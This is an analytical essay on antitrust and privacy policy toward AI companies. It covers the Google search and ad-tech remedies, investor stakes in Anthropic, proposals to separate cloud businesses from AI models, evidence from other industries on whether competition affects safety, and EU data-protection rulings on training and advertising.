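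Mehta applied this test when he refused in September 2025 to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He accepted that Google's contracts had helped it keep its monopoly, but so had better search results and steady innovation. Google's ownership of Chrome was not part of the violation. The government's expert estimated that a sale would move only 7% of the market to rivals. More than 80% of Chrome's users live outside the US, and Chrome relies on Google's engineers and data centers for many functions, including security and automatic updates.

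The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025) explains that Mehta also held that the plaintiffs had failed to show that conduct remedies would be inadequate, which is hard to prove before anyone has tried them. The plaintiffs did propose trying them first for Android, which Google would have had to sell if competition had not improved after five years. Mehta rejected that too, because they had given him no evidence that a sale was feasible or would help.

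The advertising case looked more promising for a break-up. Google runs an exchange, AdX, where advertisers bid for space on websites, and a server, DFP, that websites use to sell the space. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had unlawfully tied the two. The government asked her to separate them, but in September 2026 she concluded that divestiture was "neither realistic nor needed", as TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law* reports.

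Instead, a six-year order requires Google to let rival exchanges work with DFP as easily as AdX does and bars it from favoring its own exchange. Montoya (2026) criticizes the ruling in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*. Brinkema objected that no one had committed to buying AdX, but interested companies testified that they would have to inspect the business first, as buyers normally do. She also gave little weight to evidence that Google replaced each unfair tactic it dropped with another. A company that keeps both businesses still has a reason to favor one of them, so conduct rules need constant policing.

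The European Commission agrees with Montoya on the main point. According to Constantin (2026), in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*, the Commission examined the same conduct and said that only a sale of part of Google's services would fix it. The American result was therefore not the only reasonable one.

AI helped Google in both cases. Mehta saw chatbots as a possible threat to Google's search business. Brinkema worried that AI could disrupt website advertising, and Montoya says this worry counted against a sale. A judge asked to break up an AI company would be even less sure what the industry would look like in a few years.

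OpenAI and Anthropic would also be awkward to split because each is built around one family of models. A court could order a model copied for a second company, but it would still have to divide the researchers, customers and computing contracts. Forcing a company to sell its stake in another would be much simpler, and the government considered asking for that in the search case.

### What the search judgment does about AI

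In November 2024, the Justice Department proposed that Google sell its investments in AI companies, including its stake in Anthropic. The government feared that Google would use its power in search to dominate AI, and that owning part of a potential challenger would help.

Anthropic objected that a forced sale would lower its market value and make it harder to develop new products, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). It argued that this would strengthen its much larger rivals and harm the competition the government wanted to protect. Anthropic had an interest in keeping a rich investor, but it was right that a sudden sale of a large stake could make raising money harder.

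The Justice Department dropped the idea in March 2025. It said that barring Google from AI investments could "cause unintended consequences in the evolving AI space", according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Can Keep Anthropic AI Investment Under Antitrust Plan* (2025). It asked instead that Google give notice of future deals with AI companies, including deals below $126.4 million, the size at which companies then had to report a merger. Mehta refused this too, because Google's violation had not involved buying or investing in other companies.

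The judgment still covers Gemini. Google argued that AI products were outside the markets it had monopolized. Mehta replied that a remedy can extend to a new technology that does some of the same work and could loosen the monopoly. An Apple executive had testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because people were asking chatbots instead. Under the ruling:

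- Google may not sign exclusive contracts to distribute the Gemini app, or make phone makers install Gemini to get its app store.
- It may still pay to have Gemini or its search engine preinstalled, but partners must be free to change their defaults every year.
- It must share some of its search index and some data on what users click with qualified competitors, subject to privacy safeguards.
- It must also supply those competitors with search results while they build their own technology.

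Mehta rewrote the definition of a competitor so that companies like OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity could qualify. The remedy could therefore help OpenAI, whose chatbot was already getting more than eight times as many queries as Gemini. But Mehta refused to stop Google from building Gemini into Chrome, since Meta, Microsoft and xAI also put their AI into their own products. He thought a ban would hold back one competitor among many.

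Mehta issued the final judgment on December 5, 2025, and it lasts six years (Winston & Strawn, *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google*, 2025). Both sides have appealed. Google wants the monopoly finding overturned and argues that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (quoted in MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The government wants the court to uphold that finding but reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states say that if the payments continue, Google can use the profits of its past violations to buy future defaults (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*).

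The Justice Department and Google asked the D.C. Circuit to hear arguments as soon as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. That is more than six years after the government filed the case. A ban on payments would matter to AI companies that want to be the default on a phone, but it would not break up Google.

### Stakes and partnerships

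A plaintiff could challenge Google's and Amazon's stakes in Anthropic more directly under merger law, because Section 7 of the Clayton Act does not require proof of a monopoly.

The closest precedent involves the chemical company du Pont, which owned 23% of General Motors (GM) and sold it paint and fabrics. In 1957, about four decades after du Pont had bought the shares, the Supreme Court ruled that the stake violated Section 7 because it gave du Pont an unfair advantage over other suppliers. In 1961 the Court ordered du Pont to sell all its GM shares. Mehta distinguished that case when he refused to order the sale of Chrome, which Google had built itself, but his reasoning would not apply to a purchased stake.

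Google also sells computing power to a company it partly owns, Anthropic. But Google's stake is smaller than du Pont's and generally carries no votes, and Anthropic buys from several competing suppliers. A plaintiff would need evidence that the investment leads Anthropic to favour Google as a supplier, or leads Google to compete less hard against Claude. The case would be difficult, but if it succeeded, the natural remedy would be a sale of the stake.

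The FTC has studied these deals without challenging them. In a January 2025 report, its staff examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the deals that Amazon and Google had made with Anthropic, which together involved more than $20 billion of investment. The labs had to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. Some investors also had rights to a share of the lab's revenue, to be consulted on certain decisions, or to exclusivity in some areas. The staff saw three main risks:

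- Other labs could find it harder to get computing power and skilled engineers.
- The partner labs could find it harder to switch to another cloud company.
- The cloud companies could learn technical and business secrets that their rivals couldn't get.

The report did not conclude that any of the deals broke the law. It is most useful as a guide to the contract terms that a court would have to examine in a future case.

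Britain's CMA reviewed the same three partnerships and decided it could not investigate any of them fully as mergers. UK law covers deals that give an investor "material influence" over a company, which can be much less than control. In September 2024 the CMA found that Anthropic's UK sales and market share were too small for the Amazon deal to qualify. Two months later it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since taken control. These decisions were about the CMA's powers, so they don't show that the partnerships are harmless. With Anthropic's present sales, a similar deal would be much more likely to qualify.

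Companies can also take over most of a rival without buying it. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI start-up Inflection, including its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a license to use its models. Google made a similar deal with Character.AI that August. American companies have to report large purchases of shares or assets before completing them, but hiring people doesn't count as such a purchase, and buying a non-exclusive license generally doesn't either. The CMA treated the Inflection deal as a merger, since Microsoft had acquired the team and its know-how, but cleared it because Inflection's chatbot had few UK users. American regulators could sue over such a deal afterwards, but by then the start-up may no longer have the staff to compete.

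### Laws that would separate the layers

A separation law would avoid most of these problems because nobody would have to prove a monopoly or any misconduct. Congress considered one in 2021, the Ending Platform Monopolies Act. According to the Congressional Research Service, it would have barred certain large technology companies from running both a major platform and a business that created a conflict of interest with it. Such a law is simpler to apply than a ban on companies favoring their own products, because no one has to investigate each case, but it can forbid combinations that do no harm.

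In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman apply older rules for railroads, telephone networks and other utilities to AI. They argue that the lower layers of the industry tend towards monopoly or control by a few companies because chips and data centers are expensive to build. Their remedies include barring a company that runs an essential lower layer, such as cloud computing, from the businesses that depend on it, or letting it stay in both but requiring it to serve all customers on equal terms. They also support publicly owned computing power, which would give labs another supplier without breaking up any company.

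In *Zero Trust AI Governance* (2023), the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, and two other groups proposed barring large cloud companies from owning or having a financial interest in major commercial AI services. This rule is stricter than a ban on running both businesses because it would also cover minority stakes. *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI* (2024), by the Open Markets Institute and the software organization Mozilla, lists measures competition authorities could take, including challenging partnerships, making it easier for customers to switch suppliers, and separating cloud computing from the dominant companies' other businesses.

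| Proposal | Layers it would separate | What would happen to Google |
|---|---|---|
| Narechania and Sitaraman | Mainly cloud from models and applications | Give up Google Cloud or Gemini, or serve rivals on equal terms |
| AI Now and partners | Cloud from commercial AI, including stakes | Also give up its Anthropic shares if it kept Google Cloud |
| Open Markets Institute and Mozilla | Cloud from a dominant company's other businesses | Possibly spin off Google Cloud |

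Microsoft and Amazon would face similar choices. Meta would be largely unaffected because its data centers serve its own products. OpenAI and Anthropic would also be largely unaffected because they mostly rent their computing power. SpaceXAI might have to choose between building Grok and renting computing power to others. If it chose Grok, Anthropic would lose a supplier.

None of these rules would separate a lab's models from its applications. If lawmakers went further and required that separation, a company could sell a model to chatbot makers but not run a chatbot itself, so OpenAI would have to give up ChatGPT. That would protect the small companies that now compete with their own supplier, but it would cut a lab off from the product that pays for much of its research. Rules aimed only at cloud companies would also leave Nvidia free to invest in the labs that buy its chips.

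### The case for scale

Opponents, including the free-market R Street Institute, reply that AI companies need to be big to afford frontier models. Google's size also lets it design its chips and models together, which can make both more efficient. Opponents also argue that breaking up American companies would help Chinese ones.

Separating AI labs from cloud companies could also raise prices, because each company would add its own markup. In a hypothetical example, the computing for one task costs 10 cents and every company adds 50% to its costs. An integrated company would charge the customer 15 cents. A separate cloud company would charge the lab 15 cents, and the lab would then charge the customer 22.5 cents. Strong competition would shrink both markups, but cloud computing has only a few large suppliers.

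The argument from scale is strongest against splitting one lab into several, each of which would have to pay for its own training runs. It is weaker against separating cloud computing from models, because the lab would stay the same size and could rent the computing power it needs. OpenAI and Anthropic both built frontier models on rented computing power.

However, they did so with cloud companies' money, which AI Now's rule could have blocked. To avoid this, a law could let cloud companies invest in young labs but make them sell their shares gradually once a lab is listed on a stock exchange. Anthropic has now reached that point, so it needs Google and Amazon as shareholders much less than it did when the Justice Department dropped its proposal, though it still needs their chips.

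## Whether breaking up the companies would make AI safer

Most people who want to break up the AI companies worry about market power. A break-up that reduced market power could still make AI more dangerous. Much would depend on whether a court or legislature split a lab, separated cloud computing from models, or made companies sell their minority stakes in labs.

### What each kind of break-up would change

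Suppose a court split OpenAI into two companies and gave each a copy of its best model, half its researchers and half its computing contracts. The industry would gain a frontier developer. But the two companies would start with equally capable models, and in models of AI races, developers cut the most corners on safety when their rivals are close. A frontier training run would also cost as much for each company as it did for OpenAI. If investors would not fund both, the two might fall behind Anthropic and Google, leaving one fewer frontier developer than before the split.

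Separating cloud computing from models would not change the number of AI developers, and its effect on their funding would depend on which business the parent company gave up. If Google sold Google Cloud, it could still fund Gemini with profits from search and advertising. If it spun off Gemini instead, the new company would have to rely on sales and investors, as OpenAI does. AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* also suggests barring chip designers from investing in AI developers, which would end Nvidia's investments in the labs that buy its chips.

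A forced sale of stakes in a lab would take no money out of it, because the buyers would pay the old shareholders. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, Google's and Amazon's combined 28.4% stake in Anthropic would be worth $426 billion, more than four times what the public paid for shares in the company's record listing. Selling that much at once could make it harder for Anthropic to raise money later, but a gradual sale probably wouldn't.

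| Break-up | Frontier developers | Money for development |
|---|---|---|
| Split one lab in two | One more, or one fewer if neither half keeps up | Each half pays for its own training runs |
| Sell the cloud business | Same number | Lab keeps its parent's other profits but rents computing power |
| Spin off the models | Same number | Lab loses its parent's profits |
| Sell minority stakes | Same number | Lab keeps its money, but raising more may be harder |

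### What a break-up might improve

A very rich company can spend heavily against safety laws it dislikes. Narechania and Sitaraman (2023) argue that control of AI by a few companies harms politics and national security as well as the economy. In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for the government to break up OpenAI, which was then adding a web browser and a social media app to its products (Axios, *Sanders says OpenAI should be broken up*, 2025). Smaller companies would have less money for politics, and a government could punish one of them without losing an irreplaceable supplier. But they could still lobby together against rules they all disliked. And a break-up that only took away OpenAI's browser and app would barely affect its frontier research.

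Cutting a lab off from search and advertising profits might slow it down, though investors can provide the money instead, as they have for OpenAI. A breakup might also increase risk, because a rich parent company can wait longer for a lab to make money. Google can benefit from Gemini through better search and phones, but an independent Gemini would need its own revenue quickly and might sell riskier products to get it.

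Making cloud companies sell their stakes in AI labs would remove a conflict of interest. A cloud company can see roughly how much computing power a lab uses and can refuse to serve it, so it could restrain a reckless one. But Tech Policy Press' *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* reports that Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026, and that Alphabet reported about $28.7 billion of similar gains. Cutting Anthropic off would put such gains at risk. The safety benefit of a sale would be modest, though, because Amazon would still want Anthropic as a customer. Tech Policy Press wants regulators to unwind these stakes because they weaken competition, but anyone worried about a race might prefer Google to keep a reason to compete less hard with Anthropic.

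Another argument for break-up is that it's dangerous for everyone to depend on one company's product. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines and hospitals had to cancel flights and operations. Suppose every independently trained AI model has a 5% chance of a serious hidden flaw. If everyone uses the same model, there is a 5% chance that a flaw affects everyone. If four models share the market equally, there is about a 19% chance that at least one is flawed, but each flaw affects only a quarter of users. The average share of users affected is 5% in both cases, but society can recover more easily from losing a quarter of its systems than from losing all of them.

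This argument works for breakdowns but not for a catastrophe that needs only one bad model, such as one that helps someone start an epidemic. Four models are then worse than one, because the relevant figure is the 19% chance that at least one of them is bad. Splitting a lab also wouldn't add much variety at first, since both halves would start with the same model and its flaws.

Customers with more suppliers to choose from can also leave an unsafe one more easily, but they can just as easily leave a careful one because its model refuses too many requests or its new versions arrive late.

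### What a break-up might make worse

In models of an AI race, adding a frontier developer usually raises the risk. This objection doesn't apply to selling a cloud business or a minority stake, because neither sale adds a developer. The other objections apply to more kinds of breakup.

Stronger competition could leave companies with less money for safety. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) describe a future in which four leading companies each take in $10 trillion a year but keep only about 1% of it as profit. They think this outcome is plausible, and fairly attractive because customers would get most of the benefit of AI. But a safety measure that added 1% to one company's costs would wipe out almost all of its $100 billion profit unless its rivals had to pay for the same measure. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced in 2026 uses about 20% as much computing power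 as the work it covers, so serious precautions can easily cost more than 1%.

High profits don't guarantee safety spending, because managers must also choose to spend the money that way. Meta is far more profitable than Anthropic but gets much worse safety grades.

Breaking up the companies would also create more labs to inspect and secure. METR's team of three spent six days at OpenAI investigating one incident, and few people have the skills to do that work. If a court gave two companies copies of the same model, thieves would have a second place to steal it from.

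Finally, a break-up would take years. The Google search case has already lasted more than six. While a lab waited for a judgment, it could train several generations of models, and its lawyers would probably advise staff to avoid contact with rivals. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may already deter labs from testing models together and sharing safety information. A lawsuit would increase that fear.

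### Whether market power slows the frontier

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow explained why a monopolist may have less reason to innovate than a newcomer. Suppose a monopolist earns $10 billion a year from its current model and could earn $15 billion from a better one. The better model would add only $5 billion a year, because its sales would replace those of the current model. A newcomer has no existing sales to lose, so the same model could be worth the full $15 billion. Economists usually see this effect as a reason to break up monopolies, but someone who wants AI to advance more slowly could see it as a reason to leave them intact.

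Google's behavior before 2023 fits Arrow's account. The company had built a capable chatbot, LaMDA, by 2021 but did not release it widely. OpenAI, which had no search engine to protect, launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google announced its own chatbot about ten weeks later. Google had also worried that a chatbot's mistakes would hurt its reputation, so protecting search was probably not its only motive for waiting.

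Arrow's effect is weaker when a monopolist expects someone else to build the better model. If a monopolist earns $10 billion now and would earn $15 billion with the better model, building it adds $5 billion when no rival would build it otherwise. If a rival would build it and cut the monopolist's profit to $3 billion, building it first is worth $12 billion. Market power therefore slows a company down only while its position is secure, and no frontier lab's position is secure now.

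Economists also disagree about the overall effect of company size. Goldstein and Salib draw on work by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics. As Goldstein and Salib describe it, innovation is fastest at a middle level of competition, where companies have rivals to beat but can still profit from winning. They think the market may now be close to that point, with about four leaders and cheaper followers some six months behind. *In AI, Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress* (Jamison, 2026) argues that large companies speed up innovation.

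These writers all want faster progress, so a reader who wants slower progress would have to do the opposite of what they recommend. If Goldstein and Salib are right, a big merger and a big break-up would both slow progress at the frontier. If Jamison is right, only the break-up would, and if Arrow's effect dominates, only the merger would. Because the theories disagree about which policy would slow AI down, the hope of slowing it is a weak reason for either one.

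### Evidence from other industries

Competition can weaken safety when customers benefit from lax standards, as vehicle emissions testing shows. In New York State, private garages test cars and the state fixes the price, so garages can't compete by charging less. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. It compared garages with different numbers of competitors within 0.2 miles, allowing for each car's model, age and mileage and for the neighborhood. One more competitor raised the pass rate by roughly 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so about one in every 100 cars that should have failed passed instead.

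Several findings suggest that competition caused the leniency. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. New garages, which had few regular customers, were more lenient than established ones when they faced competition. Garages that tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as a city's or a utility's, had no customers to lose and did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby.

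Banking research suggests a different cause, which is that a company with small future profits has less to lose by failing. In the late nineteenth century, anyone opening a national bank in an American town of more than 6,000 people needed twice as much capital as in a smaller town. *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability* (Carlson, Correia and Luck, 2022) isolates the effect of easier entry by comparing towns just above and below that line, which were otherwise similar. *Once Upon a Time in the Banking Sector* (Liberty Street Economics, 2019) reports that lending grew by about 20 percentage points less over ten years in towns where the 1880 census made entry harder by putting the population above 6,000. But banks in towns with easier entry were more likely to fail in a crisis.

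*Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?* (Jiang, Levine and Lin, 2023) used a different method and also found that competition made banks substantially riskier, partly by reducing their profits. However, *Bank Competition and Financial Stability* describes a theory in which competition reduces bank failures up to a point and then increases them. Cheaper loans are easier for borrowers to repay, but a bank that earns too little on each loan can't absorb its losses.

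Airlines offer more direct evidence about profit and accidents. Among US airlines from 1957 to 1986, those with an operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher had about 7% fewer accidents the following year (3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42). The link also held when each airline was compared with its own past, so it isn't only that well-managed airlines are both more profitable and safer. The link was strongest at small airlines, and there was no clear link at large ones. Accident risk did not rise after Congress opened the industry to more competition in 1978.

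A later study by Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University looked at 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that accidents were most likely when profits were close to the airline's target. The chance of an accident was 7% lower for every 10% by which profits missed or beat the target. Managers may cut safety spending when a small saving would be enough to meet the target, though Madsen doubts that they do it consciously. If AI companies behave in the same way, quarterly targets could affect safety as much as the size of their profits does.

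Studies disagree about whether competition between hospitals makes patients safer, and how prices are set may explain why. *Is Hospital Competition Socially Wasteful?* (Kessler and McClellan, 2000) studied elderly Americans treated for heart attacks, whose care the government paid for at fixed prices. In 1991, patients in areas with the least hospital competition were about 1.5 percentage points more likely to die within a year than those in areas with the most. In England in the 1990s, where hospitals also competed on price, stronger competition was associated with higher death rates. Buyers can compare prices more easily than quality of care, so hospitals that compete on price may spend less on care that buyers can't see.

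Nuclear power resembles frontier AI in the size of the possible disaster. From the late 1990s, about half of US nuclear plants passed from regulated utilities to companies that sold electricity at market prices. Hausman (2014) found that these plants had, if anything, fewer fires, unplanned power changes and serious enforcement actions than those that stayed with regulated utilities. Their owners earned large profits while the plants ran, so a shutdown was expensive. *Market Deregulation and Nuclear Safety* corrected problems in this kind of research and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, with no statistically significant effect before 2008. The more cautious conclusion is that competition did no measurable harm. Hausman stresses that this depended on a regulator able to close unsafe plants, and that nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly.

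| Industry | Who bears most of the harm | Can customers judge safety? | Link with competition or profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | The public | Many prefer leniency | More competition, more cheating |
| Banks | Depositors and borrowers | Poorly | More competition, more failures in a crisis |
| Airlines | Passengers and crew | Mostly after accidents | Lower profit, more accidents at small airlines |
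| Hospitals | Patients | Partly | Depends on whether hospitals compete on price |
| Nuclear plants | Workers and neighbors | No | No clear harm under a strict regulator |

In everyday reliability, AI is most like hospitals. A business can find out whether a chatbot gives its customers wrong answers, so competition should reduce the mistakes that buyers notice, though it may increase mistakes that go unnoticed.

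For catastrophic risk, AI is closer to emissions testing. The customer gets a more capable or less restrictive model, and strangers bear the harm if something goes wrong. The comparison isn't exact, because drivers wanted their own cars to pass, while hardly any AI customers want help with a biological weapon. Most just don't want higher prices or more refusals to guard against the few who do. AI companies also resemble banks, since a failed lab could not pay for all the damage it caused. No US regulator can close an unsafe lab the way a nuclear regulator can close a plant.

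The evidence therefore leans only weakly against adding frontier developers, at least until such a regulator exists. The effect in New York was small, and all of these studies measured harms far more common than a global catastrophe. Competition also does not always spread misconduct. In the theoretical model in *Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis, 2023), markets with many small companies can resist misconduct if companies respond to new rivals by specializing, or if the misconduct provokes an emotional reaction. Staff might well refuse to release a model they knew would kill people, but skipping one safety test out of hundreds is much less likely to upset anyone.

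### Catastrophic risk as an antitrust harm

A court would probably not accept catastrophic risk as the reason for a break-up. Antitrust law can treat safety as part of a product's quality. If two labs competed to make their models more reliable and then merged, customers might get a worse product, and a court could count that as harm. But if a model helped someone start an epidemic, the deaths would not result from weaker competition.

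In *Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977), the Supreme Court held that private plaintiffs must show the kind of injury that the antitrust laws exist to prevent. People harmed by a race between labs would be complaining about too much competition. A year later, the Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety.

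A judge who has already found an ordinary violation has more freedom when choosing the remedy. Judge Mehta, for example, took Chrome's security into account when he refused to order its sale. A lab could similarly object that a split would give more companies copies of a dangerous model. In an antitrust court, safety arguments are therefore more likely to prevent a break-up than to justify one. Congress could avoid this problem by passing a separation law with safety as its stated purpose.

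### One project instead of many

If having more developers makes AI more dangerous, the remedy is to combine them rather than break them up. OpenAI promised something like this in its 2018 charter, which says it would "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. The charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The promise would typically take effect if the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

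OpenAI's promise would take one competitor out of the race at the most dangerous moment, but OpenAI would decide whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to qualify. It would also have to give up its lead after taking huge sums from investors. There is no public sign that it has ever invoked the promise. A full merger with another leading lab would also face a challenge under merger law.

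A merged private company would have no domestic rivals and could use its lead to work on safety, but it would still ignore most of the harm to outsiders. A publicly owned project could avoid this problem if the government took everyone's losses into account. Public ownership of computing power alone, which Narechania and Sitaraman support, would instead add competitors to the race by helping new labs start.

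Public projects also face pressures. NASA had no American competitor in 1986, but it launched the space shuttle *Challenger* on a cold morning after engineers had warned that the cold could affect its seals, and seven people died. The investigating commission found that pressure to launch on schedule had contributed to the accident. The Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany. When it became clear in late 1944 that Germany had no serious bomb program, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left, but the project continued.

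A single project would also concentrate power far more than the present companies do. If it produced superintelligence, the few people controlling it might be able to override courts and elections. Outsiders would have no competing model to use to check its results, and researchers who objected would have no other frontier lab to join. Anyone who wants to break up OpenAI because it is too powerful has even more reason to fear such a project. A national project could also make other countries race harder unless they joined it.

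An international project would spread control more widely, but governments would have to trust each other enough to join. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority own or manage all nuclear activities that could produce weapons. The Soviet Union objected that the Americans would keep their bombs while the authority was being set up, and tested its own bomb in 1949.

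## Restrictions based on privacy and personal data

A regulator that cannot break up an AI company may still be able to restrict how the company uses people's data. Companies use posts and chats to train models, personalize an assistant's answers and target ads. Advertising brought in about 98% of Meta's revenue in 2024 and about three-quarters of Alphabet's, and both companies spend much of that money on data centers. Limits on the use of personal data could therefore reduce a company's income as well as its training data.

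### What the companies use and what people can refuse

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company trains its models on conversations with the consumer versions of ChatGPT unless the user opts out, but does not train them on business customers' data unless those customers agree to share it. Opting out applies only to new conversations, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*.

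Google trains on chats with Gemini while a setting called Keep Activity is on. Turning it off keeps future chats out of training, except those sent as feedback. But human reviewers read some chats, and Google can keep those for up to three years even if the user deletes the originals.

Meta trains its AI models on adults' public posts and on conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI. Since December 2025 it has also used those conversations to choose ads, except in the EU, the UK and South Korea. Elsewhere, people can avoid this only by not using the chatbot.

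| Company | Training | Advertising | What users can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Public posts, chats with Meta AI | Chats with Meta AI, outside the EU, UK and South Korea | Training, through an objection form in the EU |
| Google | Gemini chats while Keep Activity is on | Not Gemini chats, as of October 2026 | Training, by changing the setting |
| OpenAI | Consumer chats by default | Current chat, and past chats if personalization is on | Training, personalization, and ads altogether in return for lower limits |

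OpenAI says it shows ads to help pay for free access to ChatGPT. The ads had reached the UK, Brazil and Japan by August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Advertisers do not see anyone's chats. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* also describes the ads as relying on "information that stays within ChatGPT", which is hard to reconcile with what outsiders have found. Cox (2026), in *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts*, bought two ads and learned that advertisers can upload lists of email addresses or phone numbers, which OpenAI matches to ChatGPT accounts. A list needs at least 25,000 entries before an advertiser can target the people on it. Buchodi (2026), in *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector*, found that OpenAI's tracking code on advertisers' websites can link a person's browsing there to their ChatGPT account. This was one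 researcher's test, though it drew on traffic from 936 advertisers' tracking codes.

Google already shows ads in AI Mode, the chatbot-like version of its search engine, and extended them to ten more countries in October, according to *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026). *Google planea anuncios en Gemini con datos de chats* (Dergarabedian, 2026) reports that the company is now preparing ads inside Gemini to make up for slower growth in its advertising business.

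### Privacy harm as an abuse of dominance

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, was the first to treat collecting too much data as an antitrust offense. On its theory, a dominant company that takes too much data is like one that charges too high a price. In February 2019 the authority ordered Facebook, now Meta, to stop combining people's Facebook data with data from WhatsApp, Instagram and outside websites unless they freely agreed. By the authority's count, Facebook had more than 95% of the daily users of social networks in Germany. Anyone who refused its terms had to give up the network their friends used, so the authority did not regard clicking "accept" as a real choice.

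A court in Düsseldorf suspended the order within months because it doubted that a privacy violation was a competition problem at all. Germany's Federal Court of Justice lifted the suspension in 2020, and the Düsseldorf court then put its questions to the EU Court of Justice. That court ruled in July 2023 that:

- a competition authority may find a breach of data protection law while investigating an abuse of dominance, but must consult the privacy regulators and respect their decisions
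- users of a dominant service can still give valid consent, although dominance makes it harder for the company to prove that they gave it freely
- people who refuse must be able to keep using the service in an equivalent form, if necessary for an appropriate fee
- Meta could not rely on its own business interests to personalize ads without consent.

Meta withdrew its appeal in October 2024, after giving users more control over whether it combined their accounts. The case had taken more than five years and ended without a fine.

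A similar case against an AI company would be easier to bring in Europe than in the US. American antitrust law does not forbid a monopolist from charging high prices, so it is unlikely to forbid one from collecting a lot of data. European law does prohibit dominant companies from exploiting their customers, and EU courts generally presume dominance at a market share of 50%. ChatGPT had at least 70% of US chatbot use in early 2025, according to estimates in the Google search case. A regulator that found a similar share in Europe would still have to defend its definition of the market and show that people could not easily switch to Gemini or Claude.

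### Limits on combining data

The EU's Digital Markets Act turned much of the German order into a general rule, so regulators no longer have to prove an abuse each time. It applies to "gatekeepers", very large platforms that the European Commission designates. The first six, named in 2023, were Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. Article 5(2) requires a gatekeeper to get a person's consent before combining their data from a core service, such as a search engine or social network, with data from any of its other services.

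A company with many services can use their data to build a better AI assistant. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists Search and YouTube history, contacts and call logs among the data that Gemini may collect, depending on what the user connects. A start-up has no comparable data. In the EU, Google has to ask users before using their search history in Gemini, which slightly narrows its advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither of them was among the first companies designated as gatekeepers under the EU's Digital Markets Act.

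In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million under this rule. Meta had made European users either pay for Facebook and Instagram or let it combine their data for ads, and the Commission wanted a free version that used less data. The fine equaled about half a day of Meta's revenue. The threat of further fines was probably more persuasive, since the Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue. Meta agreed to offer a less personalized option from January 2026.

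### Data protection law and training

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for any use of personal data. One basis is consent. Another is "legitimate interest", which allows a company to use data without consent if it has a lawful aim, needs the data to achieve it, and can show that people's rights do not outweigh that aim. Training on public text depends on legitimate interest because no lab could ask everyone whose name appears on the internet for consent.

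Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, tested this first. In 2023 it issued a temporary order that took ChatGPT offline in Italy, and within weeks OpenAI added privacy notices, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and an age check. The Garante continued its investigation and fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, partly because OpenAI had trained on personal data before identifying a legal basis for doing so. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy over the period. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

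The Higher Regional Court in Cologne approved a much larger use of data in May 2025, when it refused a German consumer group's request to stop Meta from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and could not achieve its aim as well with less data. Search engines could already find the posts, Meta removed direct identifiers such as names and email addresses, and users could object or make their posts private. The court also saw no breach of the Digital Markets Act, because Meta was putting everyone's posts into a single training set rather than linking one person's data from the two services.

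One weak point in this reasoning is that many posts are about other people. If someone posts about a friend's illness, the friend may not know that Meta has the post, and so may never object to its use. The court thought the GDPR's special protection for health data applied only once the person concerned asked Meta to remove the data. It was also ruling in urgent proceedings, on a provisional view of the law, so another court could decide differently after a full trial.

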